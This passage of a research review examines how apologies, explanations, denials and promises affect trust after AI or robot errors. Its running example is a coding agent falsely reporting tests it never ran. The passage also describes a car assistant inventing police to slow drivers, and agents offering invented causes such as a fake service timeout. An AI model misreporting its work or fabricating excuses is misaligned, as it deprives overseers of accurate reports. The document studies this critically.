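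In Ryser and colleagues' survey of chatbot users, far more people reported losing trust than using the chatbot less. About 58 people (31%) reported a significant loss of trust, but the researchers mention only two who cut back on ChatGPT as a supporting tool. A few others described going back to Google for information. One respondent had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as ever. Since these answers came from open questions, some people may have cut back without saying so.

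Checking was the more common precaution. In the survey, 38% said they always verified a language model's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. These figures probably overstate how much people check, because some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

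The students who used OpenClaw also wanted to limit the agent rather than reject it. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 rated it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen wanted better previews of its actions, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation. The students gave these answers at the end of a 45-minute session on a study computer, so the answers do not show what they would do with their own email accounts or how long they would keep reading the previews.

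Interviews with people who had used an agent for longer give some idea of what users change. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, agents that serve as friends or romantic partners and can also use tools. One woman's agent altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, so she changed its permissions to read-only. Another woman's agent kept choosing the wrong tools despite her corrections. After trying several fixes, she lost patience, used Claude less and moved more of her conversations to GPT. A third put her companion aside for a time, partly because its personality no longer seemed familiar and partly because she had other commitments.

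The woman who moved to GPT had lost patience with one system but had not given up on AI, which is reasonable if the fault lies in the model or its setup. Other users' attitudes changed less. One said that bugs in scheduling and tool use affected her mood but hardly affected the relationship. Another felt hurt when her agent failed to remember her, although she knew the cause was technical, and discussed design changes with it to prevent this from happening again. These users were emotionally attached to their agents in a way that few developers are to a coding agent, and most of the failures they described were malfunctions, not false claims about the agent's work.

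Feng and colleagues also distinguish limits that software can enforce, such as read-only access, from those that exist only as instructions or agreements, which the agent may fail to follow. One woman's agent disclosed her occupation in a forum post, and she asked for the post to be deleted and revised. The agent generally consulted her after that, but only under an informal agreement that it could fail to keep. The distinction matters more once an agent has misdescribed itself, because a user who no longer believes the agent's reports has little reason to rely on such an agreement.

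Enforced limits on what an agent can do don't make its reports more accurate. Read-only access would stop a coding agent from damaging files, but the agent could still claim to have read a file it never opened. Restricting it to low-risk tasks would reduce the harm from a false report but wouldn't prevent one. These precautions suit users who worry about what the agent might do, but those who doubt what it says about its work also need a way to check its claims.

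## Apologies by machines

If an agent says it ran a test and the user shows it a log with no test run, the agent will probably apologise. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) notes that chatbots apologise readily, even when the complaint has no basis. The user therefore has to check what the apology says and how much of it is true.

### The parts of an apology

Scholars have no agreed definition of an apology, but in most accounts of a full one, the offender names the offence, accepts responsibility, expresses regret, offers amends and commits to change. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) divides an apology into twelve components, including the word "sorry", an explanation, a request for forgiveness, and "demonstration", which means doing what the apology promised.

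In everyday life, people leave out most of these parts. In Harland and colleagues' example, a waiter spills coffee on a customer's book, admits to carelessness and offers to replace it. The waiter doesn't need to describe the offence, because both of them can see the wet book. A false work report leaves no such visible evidence, so if an agent says only "Sorry about that!", the user may not know which claim it is withdrawing.

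| Part | In the case of the unrun tests | What the agent needs in order to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the offence | "I reported that all tests passed, but I never ran them." | An accurate record of its own work |
| Accepting responsibility | "The test tool was working. The error was mine." | A correct account of the cause, and the standing to take blame |
| Regret | "I'm sorry I misled you." | Feelings, on most accounts of regret |
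| Amends | It runs the tests, shows the output and repairs what fails. | Tools, permission and time |
| Commitment to change | "I will attach the test output to every report." | Some means of making its later conduct follow the promise |

An agent can fully state what it did wrong and make some amends, and the user can check both against the log. Amends also have good experimental support. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compensation worked better than four other responses and also reduced people's discomfort. But a coding agent has little to offer except its work. If it runs the tests late, the user gets only what the agent had already claimed to deliver, and a refund would have to come from the company.

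A commitment to change is harder because an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one cannot keep its promise. It could save an instruction for later sessions, but it might then fail to follow it. Its developers could write software that attaches the test output automatically, but the promise would then be theirs.

Harland and colleagues place these parts in a wider framework with five elements: the offender, the recipient, the offence, the interaction between them, and the outcome. They derive three abilities a system needs to apologise for an offence someone has pointed out. It must attribute the fault correctly, explain the cause and adapt its behaviour. To apologise unprompted, it must also detect the offence, which the agent in the example failed to do.

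The framework's most useful distinction is between three outcomes of an apology: comforting the recipient, restoring the offender's standing, and informing the recipient about what went wrong and what to expect. A developer who has just caught a false report mainly needs the information. Yet Harland and colleagues found that researchers who measured this third outcome usually asked how competent or intelligent the system seemed. They mention only one study, by Jensen and Khan, that compared people's trust with what the system could actually do.

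### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the most serious kind of apology "categorical". His list of its twelve typical features includes the parts above and adds several demanding ones. The offender shares the moral principle it broke, treats the victim as a moral agent, means what it says, and feels sorrow or guilt. Magnus and colleagues call the opposite extreme a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering your call.

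Chatbots plainly fall short of the categorical ideal if they have no feelings. But Smith offers his list as a benchmark, and many human apologies fall short of it too. Magnus and colleagues therefore defend a stronger conclusion, that a chatbot's apology is never more than rote, however detailed it looks. Their case has four premises:

1. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and only a speaker with the right standing can perform it.
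2. The speaker must have attitudes about itself, such as the belief that *it* did wrong.
3. Accepting an apology presupposes an offender who can answer for its conduct and deliberately change it.
4. Chatbots have neither the attitudes nor the capacity to answer for themselves.

Most of the disagreement is about whether chatbots lack these things. The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whom Magnus and colleagues cite, think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and reply that belief would not be enough. A chatbot uses the word "I" because it learned from text in which people used it, and copying someone's "I" does not produce a belief about oneself. For example, when you hear a stranger say "I am angry", you conclude that the stranger is angry, not that you are.

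This reply is weaker against an agent that keeps a log, because the agent can distinguish its own commands from the user's and apply "I" to the right ones. Magnus and colleagues could fairly call that bookkeeping rather than self-awareness, but it lets the agent name the offence correctly.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots cannot make plans or maintain a relationship, partly because many forget a conversation once the user closes it. This argument is weaker for agents that save notes between sessions than it was for chatbots in 2024, and they acknowledge that some versions already carried information over. They also make a point that doesn't depend on memory, which is that even if a chatbot performs better after apologising, the improvement does not show that the apology expressed a change of heart. This matters to someone who wants the agent to recognise that it wronged them.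 A developer who only wants to know whether to rerun the tests can ignore it, since a saved instruction that reliably changed the agent's reports would do just as well.

A more practical worry is that chatbots apologise indiscriminately. Magnus and colleagues opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before they had told it what the question was. If an agent apologises whenever someone complains, its apology is no evidence that it has found an error. A user can test for this by complaining about something the agent did correctly. Magnus and colleagues accept that apologies would be informative if a system refused to apologise without cause and apologised more for graver mistakes.

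Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry directs attention to an imaginary chatbot and away from the world. They are willing to grant a role for pretense in a chatbot's assertions, but not in its apologies. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has argued that people treat a chatbot's statements as assertions in a game of make-believe, which can be useful in the way that "Orion's belt" helps you find some stars without believing in a giant hunter.

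Critics of machine apologies are right about the word "sorry", but most apologies contain more than that. If an agent says "I reported that all tests passed, but I never ran them", users can confirm this from the log. An agent's apology may therefore be useful as a correction even if it fails as an apology.

Harland and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper in which Kureha argues that it is morally impermissible to let machines apologise, because users may then blame the machine instead of the people who created it. They answer that nobody may have had enough control over a highly autonomous system to be at fault, and that users can distinguish a malfunction from a company's misconduct. This answer does not help a company that knew its agent often misreported tests and sold it anyway. Users do consider the people behind the machine to some extent. *Who's Sorry Now* surveyed 162 people on how far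 chatbots are responsible for what they do, and about 31% of the explanations pointed to the people who make or use them. Unlike the agent, the company also has the standing to take blame, money for refunds and the power to change the product.

### Whether apologies restore trust

People may respond to a machine's apology even if philosophers are right that it isn't a real one. Harland and colleagues reviewed 85 works published from 2020 to 2023, 66 of which reported research with human participants. In two of these, adding "sorry" to a message such as "An error occurred" was enough to raise trust. Studies that compared an apology with a refusal to accept responsibility had less consistent results, and in some studies a few participants disapproved of a machine saying sorry at all.

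Trust often recovers only partially. In a 2022 experiment by Kox and colleagues, a drone advised participants during a simulated house search and at one point gave wrong advice. Trust did not return to its starting level afterwards, but it was higher when the drone apologised. This benefit appeared among civilians but not in a parallel study with military participants.

Harland and colleagues warn against treating the starting level of trust in this experiment as the target. Participants gave their first rating after the drone had succeeded and before it had failed, so they probably trusted it too much. A drone that sometimes gives wrong advice may deserve less trust. The apology raised trust, but without a measure of the drone's reliability, the results do not show that it brought trust closer to the level the drone deserved.

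Apologies may also improve people's feelings more than their expectations. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust after a robot succeeded, failed and apologised with expressive sounds and faces. After the apology, people felt better about the interaction, but their beliefs about the robot's reliability and capabilities only partly recovered. The apology worked better after a failed delivery than after a failure to give correct information. A false report about an agent's own work is closer to the second failure, because it also gives the user incorrect information.

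### A machine caught lying

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) studied a machine that had lied, whereas the machines above had made mistakes. The study asked 341 online participants to drive a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency. The car's voice assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead, and advised them to stay under 20 mph or the journey would take much longer. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police. The assistant had made them up to discourage reckless driving.

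The assistant then gave one of five replies:

- It apologised for deceiving the driver.
- It did so in more emotional language and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologised and explained that it had lied because it expected the driver to be reckless.
- It said it was sorry without mentioning deception.
- It announced their arrival and did not apologise.

Admitting the lie generally made matters worse. Accounts of the experiment differ over which reply did best. Harland and colleagues report that it was the one with neither an admission nor an apology, while according to Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, it was the bare "sorry". In both accounts, the best reply did not mention the lie, and an assistant that admitted lying did better if it explained why.

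This is what one would expect from the hiring study by Kim and colleagues. A driver who is told that there were no police, and then hears only "I'm sorry", can suppose that a sensor failed. Once the assistant admits that it lied, what looked like a competence violation becomes an integrity violation. Harland and colleagues point out that participants learned the falsehood was deliberate from the apology itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of apologising for a lie from the effect of revealing one.

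A developer who has the log already knows that the tests did not run, so the agent loses no further trust by saying "I never ran them." But "I knew they hadn't run when I wrote the report" would be new to the developer, and the driving experiment suggests that it would lower their trust.

Admitting a lie probably should lower trust in the assistant. A driver who knows that it invents police to influence people can better judge its next warning than one who suspects a faulty sensor. When the assistant kept quiet about the lie, people rated it higher but knew less about it. Harland and colleagues observe that admitting immoral behaviour also lowers trust between people, unless the listener believes that the offender has reformed, and that well-calibrated trust serves a long relationship better than inflated trust.

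The assistant's lie partly resembles a false self-description. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, separates robots' deceptions about the outside world from deceptions about the robot's own states. The invented police belong to the outside world, but the assistant also claimed that its sensors had detected them. That claim was a false report of its own observations, similar to "I ran the tests and they all passed". The motives are less similar. The assistant lied to protect the driver, which may have softened people's reactions, whereas a false report of passing tests does not help the developer.

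The subject of a lie seems to affect how people judge it. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deception by a robot. They approved least of a robot that concealed an ability or state. They were more tolerant of a robot that lied about the outside world or gave cues suggesting an ability it lacked. The survey did not test what an apology would achieve afterwards.

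### Apologies from language models

*Who's Sorry Now* is the closest study of apologies by language-model chatbots. Participants read short conversations in which a fictional user caught a chatbot in an error, then chose between two apologies. The chatbot had given a booking time in the wrong time zone, suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who said she liked solving problems, or cited a journal article that did not exist.

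The rote apology was "I'm sorry" followed by the right answer. The explanatory one added a cause, such as the time difference. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm to Alice, such as time wasted on a false reference. All three included the same correction.

| Error | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory first, then empathic, then rote |
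| Gender bias | Empathic over both others, with no reliable difference between explanatory and rote |
| Invented citation | No reliable preference |

The invented citation is the most relevant of these errors, because the chatbot claimed to have supplied a source and had not. It is also the only error for which no apology wording clearly helped. Participants more often expected the next answer to be correct after the wrong booking time than after the invented citation or the biased suggestion. One participant contrasted confusing a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up".

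*Who's Sorry Now* suggests that people had no familiar human exchange to compare this with, since someone caught making up a source seldom apologises immediately and cheerfully offers another. Another possible reason is the explanatory apology itself. The chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, then offered a new citation, which Alice accepted at once. Anyone who believed the explanation had reason to doubt the new citation too.

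About half of the participants who picked an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. People who rejected one called it an excuse or an attempt to shift blame in 12% of their comments, and objected to unnecessary detail in 19%. Some participants found the empathic version insincere or grovelling. But people who attributed less capacity for thought and feeling to chatbots were more likely to choose it, so its appeal does not seem to depend on believing that the chatbot cares.

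These preferences between apologies are weak evidence of whether any of the apologies would restore trust. Participants could not choose to have no apology, although some complained of needless words. In every conversation, Alice got a corrected answer and was satisfied at the end. The participants were also onlookers, with no work of their own at stake.

### Why findings about blame conflict

Several experiments suggest that a machine should take the blame when it apologises. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood et al., 2022) compared apologies from a voice assistant on a smart speaker. People found the assistant more likeable and more intelligent, and thought it recovered better from the error, when it sincerely accepted the blame than when it blamed another party. Zhang (2021) tested apologies with internal and external blame, denial and no repair after three types of robot failure, in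 an online experiment with 743 observations. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises such research, describes an apology with internal blame as a robust choice across types of failure.

Studies disagree about whether an agent should blame itself or outside causes. Harland and colleagues cite work by Kim and Song in which human-like agents repaired trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming outside causes. Feng and Tan found no significant difference. Blaming circumstances worked best in the experiment described in *When Robots Say No*.

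One likely reason for the conflict is that "internal blame" covers very different admissions. A robot that reports a failure in its speech module is admitting a limit of ability, while one that confesses to putting its own goals first is admitting a breach of integrity, and people forgive the two quite differently. Internal blame will therefore tend to do well in experiments about broken modules, but almost any other response may do better in experiments about misconduct.

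It isn't always clear whether an apology blames something internal or external to the machine. In the gender-bias conversation, the chatbot blamed biases "in my training set". Some participants read this as blaming something external, though it sounds like an admission about the chatbot itself. They distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company, while researchers usually distinguish only between the machine and everything else. One research group could classify the same sentence as internal and another as external.

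Harland and colleagues also suggest that people may prefer the blame to fall where they think it belongs, but say nobody has tested this explanation directly. A plain machine seems easily affected by outside conditions, so it is believable when it blames its environment, while a talkative, human-like assistant seems more in control of itself. If this is right, the best apology would depend on the failure, and an average over many failures would be of little use to designers.

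The apologies Mahmood and colleagues tested differed in more than how they assigned blame. The most effective one mentioned the inconvenience to the user, while another said sorry only for "the mishap". Part of the effective apology's advantage may therefore have come from recognising the harm. Accepting responsibility also seems to help most when the consequences of the failure are severe.

Finally, researchers define success differently. Natarajan and Gombolay, also discussed by Harland and colleagues, tested a machine that blamed the user. This did little to repair trust, but it made people less likely to follow the machine when they shouldn't. Researchers measuring trust would consider that reply a failure, while those measuring appropriate reliance might recommend a more polite reply with the same effect.

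### When the apology is false

If blaming outside causes sometimes restores the most reliance, a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to train agents to do it. An agent that never started the tests might then write, "I'm sorry, the test service timed out." The log would contain no call to the service, so the apology would be a second false self-description, made while the user was trying to recover from the first.

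Blaming the timeout would also do practical harm, because it gives the user the wrong cause. In the earlier calculation, one discovery raised the user's estimate that the next report would be false from 5% to 9.5%, just over the threshold for checking. If the user believes the timeout story, they may decide that the false report isn't evidence about the agent and return to 5%. They would then stop rerunning the tests and monitor a service that had nothing wrong with it.

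An agent can also be wrong when it blames itself. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, Gemini apologised for "a subconscious bias on my part". The story may well have reflected a bias in the training data, but Gemini had no evidence of a subconscious one. The apology sounds frank, and a user could easily take it for an accurate account of how the system works.

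Magnus and colleagues give an even closer example, from a version of Llama. A user asked the chatbot for links to its sources. It said it could not give any, and when asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sites. When the user replied that this made no sense, the chatbot said that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions not to include direct links, and that it should not have made the claims about copyright. It apologised for the confusion.

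This is a real apology for a false self-description, and a fairly good one judged by the five parts. The chatbot names the claims it is withdrawing and accepts that it should not have made them. But the user has only the chatbot's word for the new explanation, as with the old one. Accepting the new explanation because it comes with an apology would mean trusting the part of the system that had just proved unreliable.

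In a theoretical paper reviewed by Harland and colleagues, Porra and colleagues argue that a machine is lying when it refers to feelings it does not have, and that it may lead people into unfulfilling attachments. Calling this lying assumes an intention to deceive, which the machine may lack. But an agent that says "I feel terrible about this" is still making an unsupported claim about itself, and developers who want to stop such claims could reasonably start with apologies.

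An agent should blame an outside cause when that cause was responsible. In the experiments with failing tools, agents often reported false values after a tool failed without any sign. An agent in that position should say that the tool failed. If it took all the blame, the user might lose confidence in the agent and leave the broken tool in place. A log showing the tool call and the faulty response would let the user confirm the explanation.

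When the agent can't establish the cause, an honest apology would be plain: "I reported that all tests passed. The log contains no test run, and I don't know why I wrote that they had passed. I have now run them, and two failed." Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* might have found this less satisfying than an apology with an explanation, and it could well restore less trust, although the user could not have checked the explanation anyway.

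## Explanations, denials and promises

Besides apologizing, an agent that has reported on tests it never ran can say why it did so, dispute what the user found, or commit to behaving better. Researchers who study robots call these replies explanations, denials and promises, and usually test each as a single sentence. The robot's lines in the table come from *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert's 2022 survey of research on human-robot interaction.

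| Repair | A robot's version | In the case of the unrun tests | How it should restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "I see, my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object." | "I opened last week's results file and took it for today's." | The user learns the cause and corrects their mental model. |
| Denial | "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened." | "I did run the tests. The log must have missed them." | The user stops blaming the agent. |
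| Promise | "I promise I'll do this correctly next time." | "From now on I'll run the tests before I report on them." | The user judges the agent by its future conduct. |

Esterwood also reports the hypothesis that promises work by helping people forget. Forgetting would not help a developer much, because the agent's false report is their best evidence about what to check.

Unlike a bare "sorry", each of these replies makes a new claim about the agent, so each can itself be a false self-description.

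### A small effect on average

Trust can recover without any attempt at repair if the robot keeps working. To measure what a verbal repair adds, researchers need a comparison group in which the robot fails and offers no repair. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 robot studies that had such a group, with 3,763 participants in total. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the repairs had a statistically significant but small effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". With thousands of participants, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

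The strong result for explanations is surprising given the 2022 survey, in which Esterwood and Robert found one study where explanations repaired trust and five where they did not. For apologies, three studies found a repair, two found none and one found further damage. Denials and promises each had one success and one failure, and other results depended on timing, severity or the type of violation. A small true effect could produce this pattern, because small studies often miss effects that appear in pooled data. One of the five unsuccessful studies of explanations had only 18 participants. The two reviews also chose their studies differently, which may explain some of the difference.

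Most of these robots made ordinary, visible mistakes, such as dropping a package or leading someone to the wrong place, so participants did not have to question whether the robot had done what it reported. The average is therefore a rough estimate of how much words repair trust after a visible error. If research on lies between people applies here, words would repair less trust after an agent gives a false report of its work.

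### When the robot fails again

Users may hear more than one explanation from the same agent. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot in the simulated warehouse described earlier. The robot presented the wrong box three times and offered the same kind of repair each time. None of the repairs fully restored its trustworthiness, and denials did worst throughout. Apologies, explanations and promises restored belief in the robot's benevolence about equally well, but not belief in its ability or integrity.

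The experiment cannot show whether the third mistake is decisive, as the paper's title suggests, because the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end. Esterwood reports that in a related experiment, which measured trust after every mistake, the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake. *When Robots Say No* also objects that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

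Like the drone that gave wrong advice, the robot may not have deserved full trust, since it picked the wrong box three times in ten. But lasting distrust becomes a practical problem if a robot improves. In *Robot* (2023), the University of Michigan School of Information's announcement of the results, Robert noted that workers may bypass a robot they have stopped trusting, and Esterwood noted that the robot may then never get the chance to do better.

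Another warehouse experiment tested whether repairs work better on people who think a robot has a mind. The 400 participants first rated the robot's capacity to have feelings and its capacity to form intentions, then processed ten boxes. For 240 participants, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns and each time apologised, denied the mistake or promised to do better. For a comparison group of 80, it made the same mistakes but said nothing about them, and for another 80 it made no mistakes.

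The denial in this experiment was a false report of the robot's work. The robot said it had picked the correct box, but participants could see that the box's serial number did not match the one on their screen. Even so, denials and apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have feelings, while promises showed no such link. Beliefs about the robot's intentions made no difference to how well any of the repairs worked, though the researchers had expected them to matter because a promise seems to require an intention to keep it.

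The researchers suggest that a robot seems more sincere to people who believe it has feelings. They did not alter anyone's beliefs, so people who credit robots with feelings may have differed in other ways. The result also fits poorly with *Who's Sorry Now*, where people who attributed less thought and feeling to chatbots were more likely to choose an empathic apology. Choosing an apology for a fictional user is a different task from working with a robot that keeps making mistakes, which may explain the difference. Designers could use the finding only by encouraging people to believe that a machine has feelings. The researchers warn that this may be deceptive, and an agent that did it to repair trust would be misdescribing itself again.

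Promises can help repair trust, but breaking them can damage it further. *Robots who goof* (Thomas) describes an earlier Michigan study in which promises led to higher ratings of integrity and benevolence than apologies or denials did. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation. But in the online study reported in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had only apologised. That robot's words didn't match its movements, a failure a little closer to a false self-description than getting a box wrong is.

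### Chatbots and an AI doctor

Research on conversational agents offers more support for verbal repair, at least in the short run. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people contact a simulated online shop, where the agent either misunderstood their request or failed to understand it at all. The agent then apologised, explained its error, offered alternative options or asked questions, while a comparison group got no repair. Apologies, explanations and alternative options raised trust, but questions did not. Repairs the agent made itself worked better than those that needed the user's help.

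TU Dortmund, a German university, illustrates the explanation with a panel of entries such as "Jeans: +0.78" and "Cap: -0.13". The numbers appear to give the weight of each word in the agent's interpretation of a request. A customer who sees that the agent overlooked a word can rephrase the request. No such panel exists for a false work report. A developer needs to know why the agent wrote that tests had passed, whereas the weights describe how a system classified a sentence the customer has just typed.

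In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) studied trust repair in a physical task, with people building LEGO cars with help from a language-model assistant. Trust was higher when the assistant pointed out its mistakes than when it offered no repair, and early repairs tended to work better than late ones. Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failure is important for calibrating trust appropriately, but higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

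Users may value an admission of error as much as an explanation of its cause. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. Some robots carried on without acknowledging the error. Others either gave the specific cause or said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem. People rated both kinds of admission above silence, especially when the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece. This suggests that an admission could help even when an agent can truthfully say only "I don't know why I wrote that." But every participant could see the robot's mistake, and the robots that admitted one also apologised, so the benefit may not come from the admission alone.

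The most detailed figures come from *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025), in which 512 people in China imagined consulting a chatbot about fish oil. The advice contradicted what they already believed, and their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. They then read a longer version of the conversation in which the chatbot accounted for its error, and trust rose to 3.88, recovering just under a third of the loss. The study had no comparison group without a repair, so some of the rise may have come from reading more of the conversation or answering the same questions again.

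In half the versions, the chatbot blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information. In the others, it blamed the user for providing too little. Blaming itself worked slightly better (3.99 against 3.77), but the choice accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Appearance changed the result:

| Chatbot's appearance | Blames itself | Blames the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
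| Human-like doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a human-like chatbot doctor repairs trust better by blaming the user, but a gap of 0.05 is too small to support this. The figures suggest that blaming the user hinders trust repair for a plain chatbot but makes little difference for a human-like one. In contrast, Kim and Song found that machine-like agents repaired trust better when they blamed outside causes. The two results may not conflict, because blaming users for leaving something out is different from blaming a failed sensor.

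The version with the highest average rating, 4.38, showed a human-like doctor who blamed the user and offered comfort. The comforting messages included a promise to always be there to protect the user's health, which no chatbot can guarantee. The researchers assigned the blame at random, so the ratings don't show which account was true. A coding agent trained on such ratings might learn to blame the user in a warm tone whether or not the user was at fault, for example by saying that the user never asked it to run the tests.

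### A theory of the mixed results

In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) treat trust repair as an attempt at persuasion. They use the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo proposed in the 1980s to explain why the same message persuades some people and not others. In this model, a message can change someone's attitude by two routes.

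A message works through the central route when it contains substantial information and the recipient has the motive, ability and time to think it through. A detailed explanation can work this way. On the peripheral route, the message contains little information and the recipient takes it at face value, perhaps because it sounds apologetic. Pak and Rovira place apologies and denials on the peripheral route, and a promise with no supporting detail would presumably belong there too.

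Whether a message persuades by the central route, through its reasons, or by the peripheral route, through surface impressions, depends on the person as well as the words. If a self-driving car swerves and says only that it is sorry, a passenger who saw the pothole can work out the reason, and the apology then succeeds by the central route. Similarly, a developer who has read the log may get more out of "sorry" than one who has not. But a busy developer may skim a careful explanation and notice only that the agent sounded competent.

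The theory predicts that trust recovered through the central route will last and resist later challenges, and that repeating an informative message will strengthen it. Peripheral repairs should wear off and become less effective with repetition. Distraction, time pressure and delay should make people more likely to use the peripheral route.

These predictions fit the experiments only loosely. Three explanations in a row should have done better than three apologies, yet in the *Three Strikes* experiment the two did about equally well. This may be because the task was timed, which would discourage careful thought, or because a one-sentence explanation contains too little to think about. But nobody measured how closely participants considered the robot's words, and without that measurement the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

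Most other results do not test the theory, because it predicts a difference mainly in how long the effect lasts, which a questionnaire straight after the repair cannot detect. Konopka and Wiesche found no overall difference between human-like repairs, such as apologies, and system-like ones, such as explanations. Apologies and explanations also ranked together at the top in the meta-analysis. The mind-perception study gives the theory some support, since the effects of apologies and denials depended on an impression of feeling rather than on information. The theory is also compatible with the advantage of early repairs in the LEGO experiment and with the AI doctor's slightly higher score for comfort (3.98) than for factual advice (3.77) among people who were only imagining a consultation.

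A better test would vary how much an explanation contains and how much time people have to read it, then measure trust again after a week and after another failure. To study false self-descriptions, researchers would also need to vary whether the explanation is true. Pak and Rovira's theory concerns what persuades people, so a detailed, well-argued but false explanation could persuade them through the central route, and the misplaced trust it produced would then be the hardest to undo.

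### An explanation from a source in doubt

The robots in these experiments gave scripted explanations that matched their scripted faults. An agent caught misdescribing its work has to generate its own explanation with the same language model that wrote the false report. A developer who doubts the report therefore has the same reason to doubt the explanation.

The agent may also have little evidence about why it made the false claim. It can consult the log, if it still has access, but so can the developer, and the log shows only that no test ran, not why the model wrote that all tests had passed. When the developer asks why, the model generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that answer may not describe the process that produced the false claim.

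An agent's explanation of its misreport can go wrong in the same ways as its ordinary reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to describe something closer to the plan than what it had done, more so when the departure was larger. For example, an agent might plan to run tests and then skip them. If it later explains the episode from its plan and its earlier report, it may describe a test run that went wrong instead of saying that it never ran the tests.

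Explanations also tend to bring in other facts that agents get wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported. Misstatements about what the agent had done were the most common kind of misrepresentation (679 cases, or 10.3%), but users also reported 213 misstatements about the agent's working environment and 204 about its tools or capabilities. "The test service was down" is a claim about the environment, and "I can't run tests on this machine" is a claim about tools. Either could be a second false statement, offered to explain the first.

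Users are not good at telling from an explanation alone whether it is false. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct without being able to verify them. Wrong answers were harder to spot when people saw the model's reasoning, in full or in summary, or an explanation written after the answer. The participants were judging answers, not an agent's account of its own conduct, but a developer who cannot read the log is in much the same position and has even less to compare the explanation with. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations restored more trust than generic ones, but a language model can add detail to an invented cause as easily as to a real one.

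People placed the least false trust in the model's answer when they saw points both for and against it, and they still detected errors well. A developer could similarly ask the agent for evidence against its own explanation. The agent might reply, for example, that the results file it gave as the cause was already missing when the session began. This evidence would still come from the model, but the developer would have something specific to check.

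Breaking the explanation into separate claims helps as well. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) does this for a report that the user has three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent must have called the mail service, the service must have returned three messages, and the messages must really concern the deadline. Any of these can be false while the others are true. "I opened last week's results file and took it for today's" divides in the same way:

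- The agent opened a results file. The log can confirm this, provided that the software keeps it and not the model.
- The file dated from last week. Its timestamp can confirm this.
- The agent reported a pass because of the file. No record can confirm this directly.

The developer can still test the third claim by deleting the file and assigning the task again. Several attempts are better than one, because an agent that only sometimes skips tests may happen to run them the next time. The agent's original report should also match the old file, so if the file listed two failures and the agent reported none, the explanation is wrong.

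In a good explanation, the agent also tells the user which other reports to doubt. If it based two reports earlier in the week on the old file, those need checking too. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* recommends that explanations of AI errors state the system's limits and avoid generic acknowledgements, and warns that explanations can also increase misplaced confidence. This advice assumes that AI errors are usually failures of competence, but it is still sensible when the cause is unknown, because a developer can act on "treat my last three test reports as unconfirmed" without knowing whether the agent made a mistake or did something worse.

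### Evidence for a denial

A denial is sometimes true. An agent might run the tests through a tool that the log does not cover, and a developer who saw no entry would wrongly accuse it of not running them. If the agent apologised, as chatbots tend to, it would admit to a mistake it had not made, and the developer would start checking reports that could have been trusted.

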